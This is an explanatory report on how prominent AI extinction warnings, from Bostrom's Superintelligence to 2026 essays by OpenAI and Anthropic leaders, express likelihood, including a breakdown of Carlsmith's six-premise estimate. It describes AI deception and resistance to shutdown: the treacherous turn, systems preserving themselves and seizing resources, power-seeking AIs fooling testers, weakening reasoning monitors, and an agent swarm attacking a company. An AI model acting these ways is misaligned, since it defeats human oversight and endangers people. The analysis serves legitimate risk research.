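# How often prominent AI extinction warnings state explicit probabilities

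## What counts as an extinction warning and a stated probability

Philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned for more than a decade that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or otherwise end humanity's future, but not all of them have said how likely they think that is. In May 2023 the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, quoted in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), gives no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at the company Anthropic, gave one in September 2026. He wrote on X that AI could kill all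 humans and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Samuel Marks, a third Anthropic researcher, added that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come within a few years. Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a number. All three were worried about much the same thing, so the lack of a number does not show that someone is less worried.

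From the publication of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 to October 2026, many public warnings that AI could cause human extinction stated explicit probabilities, and many did not. The count of each depends on what one accepts as a warning and as a probability, and people in this debate use the same few words for different things.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

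Extinction means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Bostrom, who defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if the event would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but people could eventually recover, and existential only if they could not.

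In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why existential catastrophe can't simply be equated with extinction. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is catastrophic only if it comes early. A claim that humanity will go extinct is therefore alarming only if it gives a cause or a date.

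Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not humans survive. AI systems that seized control and left people alive would cause disempowerment without extinction. Most writers count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, though not everyone thinks of it as doom. If humans kept the solar system and AI systems took everything beyond it, humanity would lose most of its potential, but some participants in these debates would call that a good result.

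A reader's comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how probabilities can mislead when people don't define "doom". In an imaginary conversation, Alice puts the chance of doom at 90% and Bob puts it at 5%, but Alice means disempowerment and Bob means extinction. Both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither is much concerned that AI will kill everyone. Their real disagreement, which the two numbers don't measure, is that Bob thinks losing control is an acceptable consequence of building AI.

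### Credence and p(doom)

A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Credences about AI extinction are not measured frequencies, because nobody has a sample of civilisations that built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything). Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20%, and he told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure "is really just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported. That is a reason to be careful about relying on a credence, but a person who calls their figure a guess has still stated one.

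P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, relying on a *New York Times* article of December 2023, traces the term's first known use to a Boston programmer in 2009. The programmer was apparently Tim Tyler, who asked in an online comment that May why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He was referring to predictions of the end of the world in general, not AI in particular, and suspected that people made some of them to get attention.

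L'Express credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing the term p(doom). Yudkowsky wishes people would stop using it. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his complaints, including that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen. The term has no agreed outcome or deadline, so a p(doom) figure is usable only when the person giving it specifies both.

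### Kinds of likelihood claim

Authors who discuss likelihood express it in several ways, and sorting their statements only into "number" and "no number" would lose most of that information.

| Class | What the author gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | A number, range or numerical bound, offered as the author's own credence | Hubinger's figure of over 10% |
| Reported number | A probability taken from a survey or another person, which the author does not adopt | Grey and Segerie's list of other people's estimates |
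| Verbal likelihood | A likelihood in words | "Likely", "low", "meaningful risk" |
| Default claim | A claim that catastrophe follows unless something specific prevents it | "Unless we solve alignment first, we lose control" |
| Conditional claim | A claim about what happens if some event occurs | "If a company builds superintelligence, humans lose control" |
| No likelihood | The outcome alone, as something that could happen or that deserves priority | The 2023 statement; Coxon's post |

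A single document can belong in more than one row. In his post, Hubinger gave a figure for the coming decade and also called the risk from existing models "low", as MyJoyOnline reported. The two are consistent because the figure concerns later systems. A document counts as giving a number if it states any probability of an AI catastrophe, even if it also describes risk in words.

A warning counts as stating a probability only if the number refers to the catastrophe itself. A predicted date for human-level AI, or a percentage chance that machines will do most jobs by a certain year, does not count.

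Each document's classification also depends only on its own text. Hinton signed the 2023 statement and has separately given an estimate of 10% to 20%, but the statement still belongs among the warnings that give no likelihood, because readers can't learn his estimate from it.

This report does not convert verbal likelihoods into numbers, such as "likely" into 70% or "low" into 5%. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* includes the advice to give numerical ranges instead of words like "probably" or "very unlikely", because not everyone means the same thing by them. Converting the words afterwards would mean inventing a credence for the person who used them.

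A warning marked "no likelihood" in the last row of the table can still contain an argument. Coxon named an outcome and a deadline, and wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous. He did not say how probable the outcome is, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability. An author may leave the probability open on purpose and argue for action only from what could happen, which is known as a possibilistic argument.

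### What a number needs in order to mean something

To interpret a stated probability, readers need to know the outcome, the deadline, any condition attached and whose credence it is. Hubinger's sentence is unusually clear on these points. The outcome is the death of all humans, the deadline is a decade, and "I personally think" shows that the view is his own. He states no condition, so the figure presumably covers all scenarios, including those in which governments or companies stop in time.

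People citing someone else's estimate can easily misstate the outcome it covers. Grey and Segerie write that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years. The survey question covered extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, so it is impossible to tell from the answers how much of the 14.4% concerns extinction alone.

The deadline matters just as much. King's list of current meanings of p(doom) includes the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and he notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that it ever happens. Two people who both say "10%" can disagree widely if they mean different periods. If the risk were a constant 10% per decade, the chance of extinction within a century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who says "10% this century"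 and assumes a constant risk is claiming only about 1% per decade. Nobody has good grounds for thinking the risk is constant, so these figures only illustrate how large the gap can be.

Conditions cause the most trouble. Suppose that a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, and a 20% chance that, if someone does, it kills everyone. Write S for the building of superintelligence by 2050 and E for extinction caused by AI. The overall probability of E is then

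P(E) = P(S) × P(E given S) + P(not S) × P(E given not S).

If we assume for simplicity that AI can cause extinction only through superintelligence built by 2050, the second term is zero, and P(E) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The researcher can truthfully say "20%" in one interview and "10%" in the next without having changed her mind. The 10% is her credence that someone builds superintelligence by 2050 and that it kills everyone, perhaps years later, so her credence that everyone will be dead by 2050 should be somewhat lower.

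A second researcher also says "20%" but means the overall probability of extinction. If he agrees that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, he must think there is a 40% chance of extinction once someone builds it, twice the first researcher's 20%. A p(doom) may also rise only because someone expects superintelligence sooner. If the first researcher becomes certain that it will arrive by 2050, her overall figure doubles from 10% to 20%, although she thinks the technology is no more dangerous than before.

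*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* asks people to separate the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. One commenter objects that developers will use different techniques by then, so the conditional figure may greatly overstate the real risk, and that listeners will quote it as the overall risk anyway. Both points seem logically right to me, and together they support printing the condition next to the number every time.

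The last detail, whose credence it is, matters because press reports can misattribute a number. L'Express reported that Coxon put the probability of AI killing everyone within ten years at 10%. Axios attributed the figure to Hubinger and gave it as "over 10%", which is a lower bound rather than a point estimate. Even a correctly attributed number can be ambiguous. King mentions that some people report the probability that their own reasoning suggests, while others report what they believe after allowing for the views of people who disagree with them.

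### Some hard cases

"Non-zero" counts as a verbal likelihood, even when written as ">0%" in a table. It is strictly a numerical bound, but it rules out only a probability of exactly zero, so someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and someone who puts it at 99% could both agree with it. Axios used the term in *Here's how AI could kill us all* to sum up the September warnings.

Hubinger's "over 10%" counts as a stated probability because it rules out lower estimates, such as 2%. But it sets no upper limit, so he could believe the risk is 11% or 60%. It would therefore be wrong to average his statement with other people's point estimates as though he had said 10%.

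Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted the remark beside Hinton's estimate for extinction. Amodei's remark is a stated probability because he gave a number as his own, but he didn't say the number was for extinction. "Really, really badly" might also cover a lasting dictatorship or a pandemic that kills a billion people. This report counts such remarks as numbers with an unspecified outcome, and they don't belong in comparisons of extinction estimates.

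"If anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a conditional claim. It contains no number and need not mean a 100% probability of extinction given superintelligence, since people say "if you drop that, it will break" without claiming certainty. It also leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence. Someone who put the conditional probability at 95% and the chance that a worldwide ban holds at 90% would put the overall risk at 9.5%, below Hubinger's bound.

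A remark by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, is harder to classify. According to the same Axios article, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if that happens, "most people could die". His first claim is conditional, gives a likelihood in words ("expect"), and concerns disempowerment. His second gives no likelihood and concerns the deaths of most people, not everyone. A newspaper could fairly report the remark as a warning about mass death, but he does not give a probability of extinction in words or numbers.

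### Which warnings are prominent enough to count

A warning counts if its author treats extinction or another existential catastrophe from AI as a real possibility that calls for action, and if it appeared between 2014 and early October 2026. This excludes probabilities from people who are not worried, such as those Grey and Segerie list for Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta (below 0.01%), and the investor Marc Andreessen (0%). These figures belong to rebuttals, and including them would overstate how often warnings state probabilities. Surveys are not warnings either, but a survey median quoted in a warning counts as a reported number.

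The warning must also be prominent, through either its reach or the standing of its author or signatories. It has reach if the national press covered it, it was widely read, or later authors keep arguing with it. Its author or signatories have standing if they lead a major AI company or its safety research, hold one of the top honours in science, or write on behalf of a government, an international body or a major AI company.

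View counts alone would be a poor guide to prominence, because a book from 2014 has no figure comparable to those for recent posts. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views on X, by Axios' count, and Hubinger's had 9.6 million when MyJoyOnline reported on it. The posts also had precedents. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated resignations or mass statements from leading AI companies since 2023, including a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Fortune attributes the stronger reaction in September partly to the fact that a senior safety researcher publicly backed Coxon and gave a number for the risk.

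The unit counted is the document rather than the person, so Hinton can appear once as a signatory and once as an interviewee. Ten newspaper stories about one post add nothing to the count. Each document is also assigned a venue, the kind of outlet it appeared in: book or essay, analytic report, joint statement, personal remark, official report or company document.

The result is a named list, not a random sample, so its percentages describe only the list. Among personal remarks, it probably over-represents those with numbers, because a journalist can build a headline around "10%" more easily than around "I am very worried", and the headline makes the remark prominent. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary from entry to entry. Collections like this are also much more skewed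 towards numbers, because they include only people who gave an estimate. When an interviewer asked the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda for his p(doom), he declined, saying that he was not particularly confident in his answer and that the habit of asking makes off-the-cuff numbers seem more important than they are. A count of how often people who warn about AI give a number has to include people like Nanda.

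## Books and essays since Superintelligence

Of four widely read books that warn about AI catastrophe, only *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives its author's own probability of such a catastrophe, though a book has ample room to explain one. The other three, by Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky with Nate Soares, rest on claims about what would happen by default or under certain conditions. Essays show much the same pattern, including two from September 2026 by the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

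### Bostrom's earlier figures

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, twelve years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to set the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. This stated probability covers every cause he could think of, from nuclear war to asteroids, and has no deadline, so it would be wrong to quote it as an estimate of the risk from AI.

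In the paper, Bostrom listed the sudden ways humanity could die out, which he called "bangs", roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion. The ranking shows only where AI stood among the dangers, and the fourth item could have a probability of 5% or 0.5%.

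Bostrom's conclusion didn't depend on the 25% either. He wrote that even a probability of about 1% would merit very serious attention, because so much is at stake. His own short summary of the work, in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, omits the bound and refers only to "a substantial probability" that one of these risks will claim us. Someone who read only the summary would have classed the warning as a verbal likelihood.

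In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk*, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the question. He added that the most reasonable estimate might be substantially higher or lower. These figures are lower than the bound he gave in 2002, but they don't necessarily mean he had become more optimistic, because they cover a single century and the earlier bound covers all time.

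### *Superintelligence* and the default outcome

Bostrom titled the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence* "Is the default outcome doom?", and he answers the question with an argument from several premises. The argument begins with an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system that can improve itself goes from modest abilities to far beyond human ones in a short time. The first system to do this may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it from dominating the world. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) reconstructs the argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. In his version of this premise, the system could take control of any resource on Earth, including humans.

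Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very powerful AI might be kind or might want only to make paperclips. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A paperclip maker and a system that calculates digits of pi would both do better if they stayed switched on, kept their goals unchanged and acquired more resources. Those resources could include the atoms in human bodies and the land, energy and food that people depend on. Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct".

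Bostrom spends the rest of the chapter on reasons for hope that he thinks are weak. He argues that good behaviour in confinement wouldn't show that an AI is safe to release, because an intelligent system with bad goals would also behave well in order to get out. It would turn on its makers only once it was strong enough to win, which he calls a treacherous turn. Giving the system a goal that sounds harmless could also fail, since an AI told to make people smile might paralyse human facial muscles into permanent smiles.

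In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. By "default" he means what happens if nobody finds and applies a countermeasure, and he devotes much of the rest of the book to possible countermeasures. Even without one, he calls catastrophe only "plausible" and doesn't claim to have proved it would happen.

A little algebra shows how far such a claim is from an overall probability. Write X for an intelligence explosion, K for success in controlling the system or giving it safe goals, and C for catastrophe. If we assume that catastrophe comes only through an uncontrolled explosion, then

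P(C) = P(X) × P(not K given X) × P(C given X and not K).

Bostrom's default claim concerns the last factor. Suppose, for illustration, that this factor is 0.9 and the chance of an explosion is 0.8. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 36% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) if developers have a 50% chance of failing to control the system, and 3.6% if they have a 5% chance. Two readers could accept the whole chapter and still give estimates that differ tenfold, because they disagree about how likely developers are to fail.

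In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes existential catastrophe as a plausible default outcome of creating machine superintelligence, but he doesn't give his own probability for it. He reports a survey that he and Vincent Müller conducted, in which AI experts assigned probabilities to outcomes that included existential catastrophe, and he cautions against reading too much into it. He also disputes some of the survey's answers about dates, arguing that the experts assigned too little probability to a late arrival of human-level AI.

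In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom apologises for the "possibly", "may" and "very likely" scattered through the text, but insists that he placed each qualifier deliberately and with care. He also says that the book is probably wrong in important ways. The qualifiers indicate how confident he is at a given step, but less precisely than explicit probabilities would.

Later writers did not always preserve Bostrom's qualifiers. In a retrospective on the book, Quillette (2024) listed as one step of his reasoning that the default outcome is "(very likely) doom", which is much stronger than "plausible". Betz kept "plausible" and the caveat that the intelligence explosion is itself only "a serious possibility", but he equated existential catastrophe with the extinction of human civilisation, which is a narrower outcome. Paraphrases like these can unintentionally change both the likelihood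 and the outcome. A claim about the default outcome is easier to inflate than a number, since a reader who turned 10% into 60% would notice.

### Two academic books and one number

Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. He criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI research, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. The method works while machines are weak, because people can switch them off and correct the objective. A much more capable machine with a slightly wrong objective would have a reason to prevent that, since it can't achieve its objective while switched off. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction.

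This is another default claim, that humans lose control if developers keep to the standard model and succeed. Russell doesn't attach a probability to it. He uses comparisons to argue that preparation is urgent, asking for instance whether we would call it too early to worry if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. The comparison supports preparing early for a disaster that is on its way, but it doesn't help readers judge how probable the AI disaster is, because the asteroid's course is already known.

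Russell also recalls in the book telling a 2015 meeting in Davos that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. A British newspaper soon ran an article under a headline about "sociopathic" robots that could overrun the human race within a generation, although he had only given a rough date for the technology's arrival.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated about a 1 in 10 chance that AI not aligned with human values would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. This was his highest estimate for any single source. He estimated about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 6 for all sources together.

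Ord explains his figures with unusual care. They cover existential catastrophe, not just extinction, so the 1 in 10 for AI is an upper limit on his credence in extinction from AI. He gives no separate figure for extinction. The deadline applies to the point of no return, which may come well before the worst effects. Ord also asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude, since each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI.

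Ord's estimates also account for how people will respond to the risks. Many forecasters assume that concern and spending will stay where they are, but Ord expects humanity to do more as the dangers grow. He compares the century to a game of Russian roulette in which we were heading for two bullets in the gun but will remove one before pulling the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers would be a total risk of 1 in 3, against the 1 in 6 he gives. His estimate therefore already accounts for the objection that people will act to prevent disaster.

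Ord explains roughly how he reached his 1 in 10 figure for AI. He adopts the expert community's estimate of a roughly 1 in 2 chance that AI systems able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive this century. He then argues that we shouldn't be shocked if such systems inherited our future, particularly given how hard it looks to align them. Dividing 1 in 10 by 1 in 2 gives a risk of about 1 in 5 once such systems exist, if we ignore catastrophes from weaker ones. The 1 in 2 rests on survey evidence and the 1 in 5 on Ord's judgment, so the 1 in 10 is less solid than a reader might assume from seeing it in a table. But because he gives his reasoning, others can dispute each factor separately.

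### Yudkowsky's near-certain conditionals

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on LessWrong. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can do. Most of the essay's more than forty numbered points are reasons to expect attempts at alignment to fail. One of the main reasons is that developers must succeed on the first critical try, because a system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave no chance for a second. Another is that safety methods tested on weak systems must keep working on much stronger ones, in conditions where no one could test them. Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution that training an AI towards a goal may not make it want that goal. Natural selection favoured people only for passing on their genes, but they came to want other things and invented contraception.

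The essay states no numerical probability of extinction, but it contains percentages, so a search for "%" or "percent" would misclassify it. Yudkowsky writes that if someone can get a powerful AGI to do a task that makes the world safe, with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, he will take it. That percentage is the risk he would accept. He gives his own expectation in words, writing that practically all of the difficulty is in getting to anything short of certain death for everyone. This describes extinction as close to certain if powerful AI is built with the methods then in view.

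*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought this argument to general readers in 2025. The full claim is narrower than the title. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if any group builds artificial superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The claim does not cover a system built much later, with a mature science of how AI minds work, so showing that superintelligence could be safe in principle would not refute it.

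They justify their confidence by arguing that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. Nobody can predict the route of each molecule in an ice cube dropped into hot water, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. Similarly, an amateur playing a top chess program can't foresee its moves but can still be sure of losing. They also include a detailed story of how an AI might take over, and they say plainly that events would probably not follow it. If the analogies hold, being unable to predict the details doesn't weaken their conclusion. Critics can reply that we have watched many ice cubes melt and chess games end, but nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. The analogies then show only that such confidence is sometimes reasonable, and the strength of the conditional depends on the arguments about training and control.

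Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) figures in general, and the book's central claim doesn't contain one. For a reader who fully accepts that claim, the probability of extinction from superintelligence is close to the probability that someone builds it with techniques like today's. That depends on whether governments agree on a ban, whether companies obey it, whether present methods can reach superintelligence, and whether researchers find better ones first.

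Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat that forecast as settled. They call for an international treaty to restrict and monitor large collections of AI chips, and they point out that humanity has so far avoided nuclear war. If governments adopted the treaty, the probability of extinction would fall, but the claim in the book's title would be just as true. A conditional suits their argument because they want to change whether anyone builds the system, but readers can't compare it directly with Ord's 1 in 10. Combining Ord's 1 in 2 chance of superhuman AI this century with the book's near-certain conditional would give a probability close to 50%, five times Ord's figure, assuming that developers used current techniques.

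### Essays from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The heads of AI companies have different reasons to be careful with numbers, since their own products are the hazard. Pachocki published the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026 as OpenAI's chief scientist. He expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he calls for "extreme caution". One reason he gives is that OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning to catch bad intentions, and its evaluations indicate that it can depend on this method less and less. Another is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how an AI will generalise from its training to new situations.

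Pachocki gives no probability of catastrophe in the essay and never mentions extinction. The outcome he wants to avoid is closer to disempowerment, since he writes of keeping the future "in humanity's hands" and of people not being left behind by an intellect greater than their own. He uses likelihood words mostly about AI capabilities. He has a "strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he thinks the next few years are likely to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the last ones. He says the risks will grow but doesn't estimate how large they are. He also says that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

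Less than a week later, Amodei published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says two developments convinced him: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet and could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. These figures give a date and a cost for something that "could" happen, not its probability. He also argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. That describes a change in the risk without giving its level; it could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

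Amodei's essay argues for slowing down but gives no probability of catastrophe. Its language about politics is sometimes firmer than its language about disaster. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei also raises the idea of a global pause agreed between governments, but calls such an agreement "unlikely".

Amodei explained his caution in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In a list of principles for discussing AI risk, he wrote that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He said AI might advance more slowly than he expects, and even if it doesn't, some or all of the risks may never materialise, but he thought people should plan for them anyway. This is about as clear an argument from possibility rather than probability as anyone has made in this debate. Yet about four months earlier,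 at an Axios event, he had put a 25% chance on things going very badly.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the first of these doubts, that progress might be slow, but thought the second, that the risks might not appear at all as AI advances, was unreasonable. He thought the dangers were certain to exist once AI was advanced enough, and hoped people would deal with them. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "risk". Mowshowitz means the hazard, while Amodei's sentence could also refer to the harm, which people might prevent. Anyone giving a probability for "the risk" would have to specify which of the two they meant.

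Amodei returned to probability in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel published at the end of November, after the period counted here. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risks depends on what developers and governments do, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". He is surely right that the risk isn't fixed, but one can still estimate it, because an estimate can include a forecast of people's choices, as Ord's does. Someone who prefers not to forecast those choices could give two numbers, one for careful development and one for a race.

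Like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Amodei's sentence about right choices gives the outcome of a course of action but not the likelihood that anyone will take it. The outcome is death in the title and safety in Amodei's sentence. He adds that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who thought there was a 90% chance of catastrophe could also believe that safety was possible.

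Critics pointed out these gaps within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found a number in the essay, but it was the length of a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström thought this hopelessly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50.

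The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, questioned what it would take to make the risk "very small". He read Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could probably achieve this. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. They don't believe researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. On their view, Amodei's "right choices" would have to include the global coordination that he thinks will be hardest to achieve.

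## Estimates built premise by premise

Ord's estimate for AI had two factors, the chance that superhuman systems arrive this century and the danger they pose if they do. Carlsmith (2021), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took the same approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* but with six premises. He assigned a probability to each premise and multiplied the probabilities. The result was about a 5% chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe.

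Few people have published estimates of AI risk built premise by premise. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates searched the archives of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for arguments that lay out the steps to an AI catastrophe and give each step a probability. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* didn't qualify, and the eleven arguments that did were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it that kept the same steps but changed the probabilities.

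### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems he calls APS, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what they could do if they gained power over people.

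Every credence after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
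| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

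He barely argues for the feasibility premise. The 65% is his own forecast, informed by his colleagues' research and expert opinion, and he invites readers who disagree to substitute their own number. He gives the incentives premise 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many tasks people want done. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that these capabilities won't be needed, because collections of narrow, specialised systems can do the work without adding up to a strategic planner.

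Carlsmith gives the alignment difficulty premise only 40%, even though he thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power under any circumstances. Developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and they can help by limiting its abilities, monitoring it and training it against any power-seeking they observe. The premise also requires the dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many of them unless they deceive their testers, and he isn't sure how common successful deception will be.

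If alignment proves that difficult, Carlsmith thinks serious damage is more likely than not. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that cost a trillion dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and they would probably have seen smaller failures first. But some developers will be less careful than others, and Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination.

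Carlsmith sees a large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the permanent disempowerment of everyone. An AI system trying to take over would need to get computing power, money and control of physical infrastructure despite people trying to stop it. Serious failures could also lead to recalls, new laws or bans. He notes that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries, and that people have so far avoided cloning humans. Even so, he thinks things would look dire by that stage, and puts the chance of disempowerment at 40%.

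Carlsmith gives the final premise 95% because he thinks losing control unintentionally would very probably ruin humanity's prospects, though he admits he hasn't thought about this premise much. AI systems could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services, so disempowerment needn't involve mass death. His 5% is therefore a stated probability of existential catastrophe, and he gives no separate figure for extinction.

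### How easily the answer moves

Suppose that someone agrees with Carlsmith about the structure of the argument but is slightly more worried at each step. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five credences gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.12.

Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of five premises more than doubles the estimate, from 5% to 12%. Subtracting ten points from each lowers it to about 1.8%. Small differences in the same direction can therefore change the estimate severalfold, even though it would be hard to defend choosing 40% over 50% for a premise like disempowerment.

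A change of ten percentage points affects the total more when the starting credence is lower. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 50% multiplies the total by 1.25, while raising incentives from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125. The total is therefore most sensitive to alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the premises with the lowest credences.

When Carlsmith put low and high values into the premises, the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and says the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market.

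He also has two broader doubts. The scenario seems to him very specific, and specific visions of the distant future are usually wrong. And most of the people he discusses AI with are his friends and colleagues, many of whom chose their work because AI worries them. He tried to allow for both doubts when setting his credences but found it difficult. These are mostly reasons to think 5% is too high. But he says he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

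In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to over 10%. Bates could find no account of which premises had changed. Even if Carlsmith had become completely certain of feasibility and incentives, the product of his other four credences would have been only 9.9%. So he had probably also become more worried about at least one of the later steps, or about scenarios outside the chain. Because the revised figure is a lower bound with no breakdown, readers have less to examine than they did with the 5% it replaced.

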